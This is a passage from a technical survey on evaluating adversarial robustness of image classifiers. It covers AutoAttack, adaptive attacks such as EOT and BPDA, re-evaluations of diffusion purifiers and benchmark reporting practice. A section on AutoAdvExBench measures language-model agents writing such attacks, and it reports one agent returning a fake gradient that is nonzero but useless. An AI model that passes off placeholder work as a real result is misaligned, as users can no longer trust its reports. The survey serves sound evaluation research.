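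Broad conclusions about groups of models are less sensitive to the choice of attack than rankings of individual defenses. *Beyond Accuracy* compares 326 ImageNet models and reports that its measure based on FGSM and PGD leads to very similar conclusions to AutoAttack. Its conclusions concern groups of models, for example that adversarial training improves robustness, or that transformers lose some robustness with more training data. Averaging over many models hides errors in individual figures, and most of these models come from ordinary image classification research and weren't designed to resist attacks. The result is a fair argument for using attacks that need little compute in large surveys. It doesn't carry over to a new defense on CIFAR-10, because the defense's design may make those attacks fail.

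Another objection is that the common test itself is bad. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues, 2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so strongly that even simple detectors find nearly all of them, and that results on small images such as CIFAR-10's don't generalize well to larger ones. The 727 attacked images described earlier, which people could no longer classify reliably, also suggest that 8/255 is too large for some pictures. These are good reasons not to treat an AutoAttack score as a measure of safety in practice, but weaker reasons for each paper to choose its own test, because an agreed test still compares models under the same conditions even if its limit is questionable.

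## When the standard suite is not enough

AutoAttack's results are comparable because it runs the same test on every model, but some defenses break the assumptions behind its attacks. The gradient attacks assume that the model has a usable gradient and gives the same answer to the same picture every time. All four attacks count a wrong label as a success, although a defense with a detector may still reject the picture. When one of these assumptions fails, AutoAttack still reports a robust accuracy, but it is usually too high. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for one particular defense.

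Designers can also fit a defense to a fixed suite, deliberately or not. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a test set. Someone who adjusts a defense until it does well under known attacks has in effect trained on them, so only an attack built after the defense is finished gives an independent check. MeanSparse is a mild case, since its gain under AutoAttack disappeared under an attack that accounted for the added operation.

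### Averaging over randomness

The standard way to average over a randomized defense's draws is expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step, the attacker computes the gradient for n separate draws of the random value r and moves along their mean:

∇E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(f_{r_j}(x), y), summed over the draws j = 1, …, n.

The random error in this mean shrinks with the square root of n, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step against Stochastic Activation Pruning, a 2018 defense that randomly switches off units in each layer. The defense's original evaluation used a single gradient step. EOT reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Another 2018 defense randomly resized and padded ImageNet images. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy and considered an attack over more random choices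 computationally impossible, but EOT reduced accuracy to 0%.

The attack has to do the averaging inside each step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense called Mixup Inference, which blends the input with 15 other images and averages the logits. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which rarely helps because each run has followed a bad gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead took the gradient through the whole blending operation at every step. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defense.

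Randomness also makes it harder to define a successful attack. One defense in the same study misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time when they were submitted repeatedly. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who can resubmit a picture has a better than even chance of getting a wrong label within 14 tries. Athalye and colleagues therefore also used a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabeled the picture ten times out of ten. Under that rule, accuracy was still below 10% for Stochastic Activation Pruning at 0.031 and 0% for the resizing defense.

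### Replacing a step that has no gradient

When a filter g in front of a classifier f has no useful derivative, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces g with a smooth function on the backward pass only. The identity function often works because a filter is supposed to leave the picture roughly as it was, so g(x) ≈ x. The approximate gradient is then the gradient of f at g(x). Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all, presumably because the attack then targets a different classifier. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them.

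Thermometer encoding, another 2018 defense, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced each threshold with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031 fell from the published 50% to 0%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The combination was worse because its designers had trained it against an attack too weak to find the adversarial examples that mattered.

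A third technique handles defenses that run a long optimization loop g on the image, where the gradient exists but vanishes or explodes during backpropagation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the loop doesn't change h(z), meaning g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z without backpropagating through g.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Six of these failed completely, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks didn't contradict the claims made for them.

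### Attacking the defense's own objective

Almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the performance of all of them. They had picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that a paper's robustness figure can be wrong even if the paper includes an adaptive attack. The necessary techniques already existed, but many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering what their own defense would require.

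The most common mistakes concern the loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy may not be consistent for a defense with a detector, because raising it can make the image easier for the detector to catch.

The Odds Are Odd, one of only two defenses with a large gain on CIFAR-10 in Mahmood and colleagues' surrogate test, is a good example. It rejects a picture if added noise costs the predicted class an unusual amount of its lead over the other classes. PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, which shrinks a lot under noise. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label. The detector catches both kinds of picture. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture x_t from another class and minimized

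‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²,

so that the attacked picture had nearly the same logits as a normal picture of the wrong class. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the attacked pictures when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. After Tramèr and colleagues added EOT to this objective, it caught none, compared with a published detection rate of 71.4%. The designers had tried EOT too, but with the usual PGD loss, so the attack still produced pictures with a suspiciously large lead.

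Another defense trains the network so that its internal features land near a fixed centre for each class, then picks the class with the nearest centre. The network's largest logit is near 0 and the others are near −200, which makes cross-entropy hard to maximize. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. An attack that directly minimized the distance to each wrong class's centre, one class at a time, lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%.

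The table gives results from both studies on CIFAR-10, with L-infinity limits.

| Defense | Limit | Earlier attack | Adaptive attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Ramps on the backward pass |
| PixelDefend | 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Class centres | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% | Distance to the wrong centres |
| Error Correcting Output Codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Numerically stable logits, nine targets |
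| ADP | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | More and larger steps, then a second kind of attack |
| Mixup Inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Gradient through the blending |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Slope estimated over a wide region |

The attacks in the last column are mostly simpler than the defenses. Error Correcting Output Codes, for example, combines several networks, but its gradients failed because its implementation applied a sigmoid and then two logarithms, which is numerically unstable. Removing the unneeded operations and using the Carlini–Wagner loss was enough to bring accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts per class, caused most of the remaining drop.

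### k-winners-take-all, step by step

In k-winners-take-all, the activation function (the simple nonlinear operation after each layer) is

φ(y)_j = y_j if y_j is one of the k largest values in the layer, and 0 otherwise.

In the version with the best published results, k is a tenth of the layer's size. A very small change to the image can change which units win, and the output then changes abruptly, as the designers intended. They reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

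Tramèr and colleagues began by reading the original evaluation. It used only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and some of its attacks minimized the L2 norm although the limit was L-infinity. The only black-box attacks went through a separately trained surrogate, which the designers considered the strongest black-box method. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy of 50% or less. (Mahmood and colleagues' surrogate attack on this defense did much better, but at a larger limit.)

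They then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Next they plotted the correct class's lead as they moved away from an image in a random direction. Within changes of 0.1% of the pixel range, the lead stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again. A gradient gives only the slope of one of these plateaus, so it doesn't indicate where the next jump leads.

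The final attack therefore estimated the average change in loss across a region about as wide as the perturbation limit. At each step, it used 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, in opposite pairs, to average out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which uses an ordinary activation function, keeps about 44%, so k-winners-take-all seems to have removed the benefit of adversarial training.

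The attack evaluates the network about 2 million times per image, over 200 times as often as AutoAttack does on an image that survives all four of its attacks. That is too much computation to run on every model in a benchmark. It made sense here only because the earlier steps had shown what was wrong with the gradient.

### Diffusion purification

Some of the most disputed recent figures come from defenses that clean the picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps. The best known is DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022), which adds random noise to the picture, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. An attacker has to average over the noise and backpropagate through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory.

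The adjoint method saves memory by recomputing the intermediate results during the backward pass. Its gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, use a surrogate process instead. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker computes the gradient through a shortened version and tests the image on the full one. The gradient is slightly wrong, but Lee and Kim found that the resulting attack was stronger. For this reason, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which proposes a newer defense, uses surrogate gradients in all its experiments.

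Lee and Kim also propose a purifier, which cleans the image in several rounds with increasing amounts of noise. They attacked it using gradients from several shortened versions of it and reported the lowest accuracy across these attacks. This is a good precaution, since nobody can tell in advance which version will give the most useful gradient.

*ADBM* (2024) reports that these improvements lower DiffPure's robust accuracy from the original 71.29% to 51.13% with an attack that follows Lee and Kim's practice, and to 45.83% with *ADBM*'s own attack. *ADBM* proposes a rival purifier, so a low figure for DiffPure helps its case somewhat. But an attack's success is easier to verify than a defense's, and the attack that follows Lee and Kim's practice already produces most of the drop.

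Later papers don't always use the lower figures. Two papers in the previous section still list DiffPure at over 70%, which makes it look about 25 points more robust than it is.

One of the two is by Lin and colleagues, who argue that their purifier is harder to attack because it is an algorithm without fixed parameters. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a white-box attacker can run the same algorithm and approximate its gradient even if it has no weights. PixelDefend's designers also considered an attack through their whole purifier impractical, because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, but BPDA later cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%.

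### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The 2024 defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers, computed on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its designers reported robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the randomness and the way of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques reduced the accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

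The first version of this re-test was also wrong, because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. With a limit of 8/255, that is nearly a third of the full pixel range. The *Note on Implementation Errors*, described in the section on perturbation limits, was right to object to attacks that exceed the limit. But the corrected version, which also includes results from a second, independent team, still removed most of the claimed robustness, and its CIFAR-100 figures were lower than the note's own preliminary ones. An adaptive attack is new code that few people have tested, so its output needs to be checked against the perturbation limit like any other attack's.

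### Reports since 2025

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews more recent re-evaluations. Kassis and colleagues reported in 2025 that diffusion purifiers lose their robustness once the attack computes correct gradients and the evaluator samples enough of the randomness. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this. Talluri describes a second study, by Xiao and colleagues, as independent confirmation.

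Two other results concern models for which AutoAttack usually seems sufficient. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, the form of adversarial training mentioned earlier, can mask gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. Guo and colleagues identified imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the attack in a poor direction. Their attack, which splits the margin loss into its individual terms, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

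These results deserve some caution because Talluri gives no margin for the 16 wins, and earlier suites often beat AutoAttack on leaderboard models by only a few hundredths of a point. The review also wrongly reports that AutoAttack caused drops of more than 10 points in most cases, when the count was 13 of 49. Still, the TRADES finding is a useful warning that using a well-known training method doesn't guarantee usable gradients.

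### Signs of a weak attack

An evaluator usually can't tell from the final figure whether the attack was too weak, but the attack's behaviour often gives it away.

| Sign | Next step |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attacks | Use BPDA, or estimate the gradient from queries |
| One step does better than many | Plot the loss at each step, then change the step size or the loss |
| Random sampling finds examples that the gradient attack missed | Look for the component that spoils the gradient |
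| Accuracy stays well above zero at a very large ε | Debug the attack at that ε before going back to the real limit |
| More steps or restarts still lower accuracy | Keep increasing them until the figure settles, then try a different kind of attack |
| An adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defense | Rewrite its loss |
| AutoAttack prints a warning | Find which assumption failed and switch to a suitable version or an adaptive attack |

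Before anyone attacked thermometer encoding properly, its results already suggested that its designers' white-box attack was too weak. That attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, while examples transferred from another network left it with only 67%.

Error Correcting Output Codes showed the fourth. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.5, where the true figure can't exceed 10% because the attacker can turn every picture grey. They took the fall in accuracy as the limit grew as proof that the gradients were sound, but they should have checked how far it fell.

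The evaluation of ADP is the clearest case of an attack that stopped too early. ADP's designers ran PGD for ten steps of ε/10 and reported 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, which was the limit for a single run of PGD, since more steps made no difference. Three repetitions lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5% and, after a few repetitions, to 0%.

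AutoAttack's code runs its own checks and warns the user if the model's output varies between runs, the model seems to return probabilities instead of logits, the gradients are zero, the model runs an optimization loop at prediction time, or the Square Attack breaks pictures that the gradient attacks missed. A model can pass all these checks and still have misleading gradients, so Popovic and colleagues' objection to Athalye and colleagues' list applies here too.

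### Testing the attack itself

A more direct test is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep the defended network's earlier layers and, for each test picture, train a new two-class output on top of them, so that the original gets one label and at least one picture within the limit gets the other. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that can't find one is probably too weak for the real defense as well.

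The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had since broken these defenses passed. This is good evidence that the test separates weak attacks from strong ones. A pass is less informative than a failure, because a planted example may be easier to find than a natural one. The evaluator should at least check that random search doesn't also find the planted examples.

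Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for problems in the record of the attack's run. They define six indicators, each with a suggested fix:

- The gradient is missing or zero.
- The model's predictions change from run to run.
- The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later picture that fails.
- The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
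- The example fools the approximation used for the gradient, but not the real defense.
- The attack fails even without a perturbation limit.

The third is a bookkeeping error, and keeping the best image from the entire run fixes it. Tramèr and colleagues made this correction in their attack on Error Correcting Output Codes. The fifth matters most for BPDA, because it means the substitute function is too different from the step it replaces.

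Talluri's software combines several such diagnostics. According to his paper, 92% of the configurations it flags do have gradient masking, so the other 8% are false alarms. The 92% figure doesn't measure how many masked models the software misses, which is what an evaluator most needs to know.

### Why a benchmark needs both figures

Adaptive attacks get closer to the true robust accuracy than the standard suite does. Adversarially trained k-winners-take-all networks had a robust accuracy of 50.0% in their designers' evaluation, 18.50% under AutoAttack, and 0.16% under the adaptive attack. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call non-adaptive evaluation "of very limited utility" and ask evaluators to assume an attacker who will take as much time as needed.

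An adaptive attack's result depends on who designed it and how long they worked on it. If two defenses have robust accuracies of 30% and 40% under adaptive attacks, the only difference may be that the first faced a better attacker. A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can check the adversarial examples, but a failed one may mean only that the attacker ran out of ideas. Croce and Hein note that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with poor evaluations, and they built AutoAttack partly because it doesn't need an expert to tune it.

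A benchmark should therefore report both accuracy under the fixed suite, which compares defenses under equal effort, and the lowest accuracy under any valid attack, which is the best available estimate of each defense's robustness. Both are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they can differ without contradicting each other, and the gap between them is the least amount by which the suite overestimates robustness. For the eleven leaderboard networks mentioned earlier, an additional attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points, so ranking them by AutoAttack is reasonable. For k-winners-take-all, the gap is about 18 points, so its AutoAttack score shouldn't determine its place in any ranking.

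This somewhat penalizes defenses that attract expert attention, but ignoring a known successful attack would be worse because it would reward a defense for vulnerabilities that the suite happens to miss.

### Language-model agents as attackers

If software could design adaptive attacks, every defense could face the same attacker with the same budget. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how close language-model agents have come to designing such attacks. These agents are language models that can write code, run it and react to the results. The agent receives a defense's code, a perturbation limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10) and 1,000 images, and must return an attacked version of each image.

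The benchmark draws on about 612,000 papers, filtered down to 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of that code could not be made to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark also includes 24 defenses from a self-study course, which are based on published ideas too but have short, clean code. An attack succeeds if it reduces robust accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy.

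The early version of the study shows where agents get stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the 51 real-world implementations at the time, worked through four stages:

| Stage | Implementations completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on a picture | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful attack with many steps | 11 |

In 20 of the 40 failures, the agent never got the defense to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Other failures involved gradients. In one case, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable defense in code that returned the sum of the pixel values as its gradient, which is nonzero but useless. When a defense had masked gradients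 that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix.

The conference version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has the highest published scores:

| Attacker | Course defenses broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two models differ by 4 points on the course defenses and by 17 on the real-world ones, so success on course exercises is a poor guide to success on research code. The scores are more than a year old, and language models have since become much better at programming. Current agents would probably break more of the real-world defenses, particularly those where the obstacle was an old library.

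Even a perfect attacker wouldn't score 100%, because the collection includes some adversarially trained networks and the success criterion doesn't measure whether an attack disproves a published claim. AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' network with just over half of its clean accuracy, so a slightly less robust network would count as broken even if its designers had reported its accuracy correctly. A defense that fell from a claimed 70% to 50% might not count as broken, even though the attack disproved its claim.

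Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defenses. Agents have weakened that conclusion, since they can choose a strategy for each defense. In the early version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so a benchmark could afford to run the same agent on every submission and repeat the runs to see how much the result varies.

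Automation would make the effort more equal, but the results would still be upper bounds, and an agent's failure would be hard to interpret. If the agent can't install an old library, the defense looks robust for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples. An agent may also do better on defenses whose published breaks were in its training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much in their tests, because giving the agents the attack papers barely helped, but stronger models may make better use of those papers. A newer agent will also find adversarial examples that an older one missed, so its figures would be comparable only with others from the same agent, budget and instructions.

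## Running and reporting a comparable benchmark

Two evaluators who run the same attacks can still publish results that aren't comparable if one retrained a defense that the other downloaded, or if they used different test images. The procedure below removes most of these differences and records the rest.

1. Write down the threat model: the norm, ε, the pixel scale, whether the attacks are untargeted, and what the attacker knows. Put any normalization inside the model.
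2. Ask each defense's developers for the exact weights behind their published figures. If they can't supply them, retrain the defense and record every departure from the original.
3. Measure clean accuracy and compare it with the published figure. Explain any difference before attacking the model.
4. Run the same suite, with the same settings, on every model and on an undefended network of the same architecture.
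5. Run the checks for a weak attack from the previous section.
6. Where a check fails, add an adaptive attack and report its result separately.
7. Publish the outcome for every image, together with the code, weights and library versions.

Some defenses complicate the first step by relying on a secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out from queries. Random numbers drawn fresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. The secret transformations in Buffer Zones are a doubtful case because replacing one means retraining the network behind it.

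The third step is to check that the developers' own weights reproduce the published clean accuracy almost exactly. A gap of even 0.1 points, or ten test images, suggests that the preprocessing differs. Croce and colleagues found that changing library versions moved clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points on 5,000 ImageNet images, probably because of small differences in resizing. They noticed no such problem on other datasets.

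A published clean accuracy may also come from a filtered test set. Mahmood and colleagues measured 87.48% for the Distribution Classifier on CIFAR-10, which agreed with its designers' result, but both groups had used only images that the underlying network already classified correctly. On all 10,000 test images, the accuracy was about 83%.

The undefended network in the fourth step tests the attack code. In RobustBench's L2 test, an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy has 0.00% accuracy under attack, so if yours keeps 30% under a similar attack, the code probably has a fault, such as a wrongly scaled ε. The undefended network also shows how much clean accuracy each defense loses.

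A table with one row per test image is enough to report the results. Each row should give the correct label, the prediction on the clean image, and the prediction and largest pixel change under each attack. The attacked images are also worth publishing, because anyone with the model can use them to confirm every success with one forward pass per image. A full CIFAR-10 test set takes about 123 megabytes per attack at 32-bit precision. Carlini and colleagues also ask developers for a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a given input, because research code often does this only as part of a larger and faster evaluation.

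### What AutoAttack leaves to the evaluator

Carlini and colleagues published their checklist in February 2019, a year before AutoAttack, which now covers several of its items. They based each item on several failed evaluations whose flaws it would have revealed. They also warned against following the list mechanically, since a useless defense could satisfy all of it, while some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not.

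| Item on the 2019 checklist | With AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| State a precise threat model | Still necessary |
| Report clean accuracy, and the rejection rate for detectors | Still necessary |
| Release code and weights | Still necessary |
| Attack the complete defense, including filters and detectors | Still necessary |
| Plot accuracy against ε, up to a limit where every model fails | Still necessary |
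| Use different kinds of attack, one of them gradient-free | Covered |
| Start from random points and try several step sizes | Covered |
| Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it | Covered |
| Check that doubling the iterations changes nothing | Still necessary on at least a few models |
| Try a label-only attack and examples from a similar network | Not covered; most useful when a check fails |
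| Average over randomness, approximate steps without gradients | Needs the randomized version or an adaptive attack |
| Adapt the attack to the defense | Not covered |

Carlini and colleagues want an adaptive attack on every defense, while the procedure above uses one only where a check fails. Their rule is right for researchers proposing a new defense, who make a claim about one system and know it best. It is hard to apply to a benchmark of fifty adversarially trained networks, because the custom attacks would take months and probably lower most scores by a few hundredths of a point. A benchmark should still use an adaptive attack on any defense with an unusual component, such as a filter, a detector or a new activation function, even if every check passes.

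The checklist also covers results quoted from other papers. If a defense's designers claimed 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack reduced it to 80%, every paper after that should list 80%.

### Rebuilding a defense without its code

Retraining or rebuilding a defense can take longer than attacking it. When Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long on reimplementation as on the security evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues had an easier time two years later because they could get the source code of all thirteen defenses they studied, which they used to look for weaknesses.

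Mahmood and colleagues had no such luck with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), since its designers had published code snippets for the individual transformations but no complete program. Mahmood and colleagues listed what they had to change when they rebuilt it:

- The snippets were written for an older version of an image-processing library. The wavelet denoising code didn't run on the newer version, so they rewrote it with less random settings.
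- Some sequences of transformations produced images containing invalid numbers. This happened for 47 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with five transformations, and the program then drew a new sequence.
- Two of the ten groups of transformations, colour-space changes and conversion to greyscale, make no sense on Fashion-MNIST, so the version for that dataset has only eight.
- The designers' training recipe worked badly on small images.

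The last change had the largest measured effect. BaRT's designers started from a network trained on ordinary images and trained it for 50 more passes on transformed ones. On CIFAR-10, this gave 98.87% accuracy on the training images but 62.65% on the test images. Mahmood and colleagues then trained a new network on transformed images from the start, which raised test accuracy to 70.53%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same change raised test accuracy from 77.80% to 80.41%.

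An evaluator who followed the original recipe would therefore have tested a version of BaRT with almost 8 points less clean accuracy, and might have blamed the defense for the difference. Mahmood and colleagues chose between the recipes by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the winner's score, but by far too little to explain an 8-point gap. The effect of the less random denoising is harder to judge, because they didn't measure it separately.

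They also had no published CIFAR-10 figure to check their work against, so they could not carry out the third step of the procedure. In such cases a results table should name the model as "BaRT, rebuilt by Mahmood and colleagues", because a low score may be specific to the rebuilt version. The clean accuracy of a randomized defense should also be measured several times. Mahmood and colleagues note that BaRT's clean accuracy can vary by a few percentage points between runs, and their tables imply both 75.1% and 74.4% for the version with four transformations.

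### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the pictures that a classifier might meet, so a robust accuracy measured on it is partly a matter of chance. If a model classifies a share p of n test images correctly under attack, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 50%, this gives ±3.1 points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000. If two evaluators test two such models on separate sets of 1,000 images, the errors combine, and the difference between the models is uncertain by

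1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 4.4 points.

A lead of three points in that comparison could easily be due to chance. The interval doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attack missed, and finding them could only lower the figure.

Testing both models on the same images gives a much more precise comparison, because some images are easy for both models and others are hard for both. Suppose the outcomes for 1,000 images are as follows (the numbers are invented):

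| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 450 | 70 |
| A fails | 40 | 440 |

Model A's robust accuracy is 52% and model B's is 49%. The 890 images on which they agree contribute nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the 70 that only A classifies correctly and the 40 that only B does. With b = 70 and c = 40, the difference and its interval are

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 3.0 ± 2.0 points.

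The paired interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 5 points, so A is probably better than B under this attack. If A and B had been tested on separate sets of images, the interval would be ±4.4 points and would include zero. With the same proportions on all 10,000 images, the paired interval would shrink to ±0.65 points.

This calculation requires per-image outcomes, because 52% and 49% alone don't determine b and c. Publishing these outcomes also lets others compare new models with the old ones without attacking the old ones again.

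Evaluators seldom have a good reason to test fewer than 10,000 images from either dataset. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set in 11.8 hours on one graphics card from 2017, for a WideResNet with 62.82% robust accuracy. Evaluators who need a subset, for example because a defense takes a long time to purify each image, should draw it once at random, use it for every model, and publish the image indices. RobustBench does this for ImageNet with 5,000 images.

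### Training runs and attack seeds

The paired test compares two particular networks, so it can't show that one training method is better than another. Because training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, the same method produces a somewhat different network each time. Testing on more images doesn't reduce this variation.

Suppose robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an evaluator trains three networks with each of two methods. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.5 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.41 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval is about ±2.8 standard errors, or ±1.1 points. With five runs per method, it narrows to ±0.7 points. Many papers claim improvements of about this size from a single training run, which shows only that one network did better than another.

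The evaluator should report each training run separately and base any claim about a method on the spread between runs. Pooling three runs on 10,000 images as though they were 30,000 independent tests would make the result look much more certain than it is. When retraining takes too much compute, as with the largest networks, the evaluator should limit the claim to the network tested.

The attack's random choices matter far less for an ordinary network. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on the WideResNet above, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.016 points. For a randomized defense, the evaluator also has to state what counts as a successful attack, such as ten wrong predictions out of ten.

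### RobustBench as a working example

RobustBench comes closest to following this procedure in public. Its maintainers had learned from earlier attempts. The RobustML website collected claims and outside evaluations but ran no attacks itself, and it received submissions too rarely to stay current. Another benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged accuracy over several attacks instead of counting the images that were still classified correctly under every attack.

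RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimization loop at prediction time because a fixed suite of attacks can't test them reliably. When gradients are zero, the evaluator has to use gradient-free attacks, which tend to be weaker, or an approximation made for that defense. Averaging over a model's randomness doesn't always produce a strong attack, and backpropagating through an optimization loop is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

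To add a model, developers must have a public paper and give the maintainers the weights. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model using the developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if the developers never send the weights.

Each CIFAR-10 entry gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. AutoAttack warns the user when the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The maintainers chose this rule after testing a k-winners-take-all network. On that network, 30 restarts of the Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, while the adaptive attack lowered it to 0.16%.

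Another label marks models trained on extra data, which raises both clean and robust accuracy. This label doesn't necessarily cover generated images. For one early entry near the top that used additional synthetic images, the leaderboard mentioned them in a note but didn't apply the label. The best recent networks rely on very large numbers of generated images, so readers comparing training methods need to check the notes as well.

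### The leaderboard's size and upkeep

In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024, on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity 8/255. Of these, 26.5% had used extra data. There were another 20 models for L2 on CIFAR-10, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet. In the 2021 version of Croce and colleagues' paper, the CIFAR-10 lists had 63 entries for L-infinity and 18 for L2, so the L2 list has hardly grown.

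Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy robust models lose. The 7.6-point average loss given in the first section includes many approximate matches, because nobody has published the ordinary clean accuracy of some of these architectures. The average loss is 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match, so the approximation makes little difference. The best ordinary classifier of any architecture reaches 99.5%. The 98 models are on average 12.0 points below that, and the ten most robust are 5.9 points below it.

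These baselines come from other papers and code collections, and Bunzel did not retest them under common conditions. Some claims in his figure captions, such as that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, contradict his tables, so the tables are the better source. He is still right to recommend that papers report an ordinary baseline, which takes little extra work when the evaluator already needs an undefended network to test the attacks.

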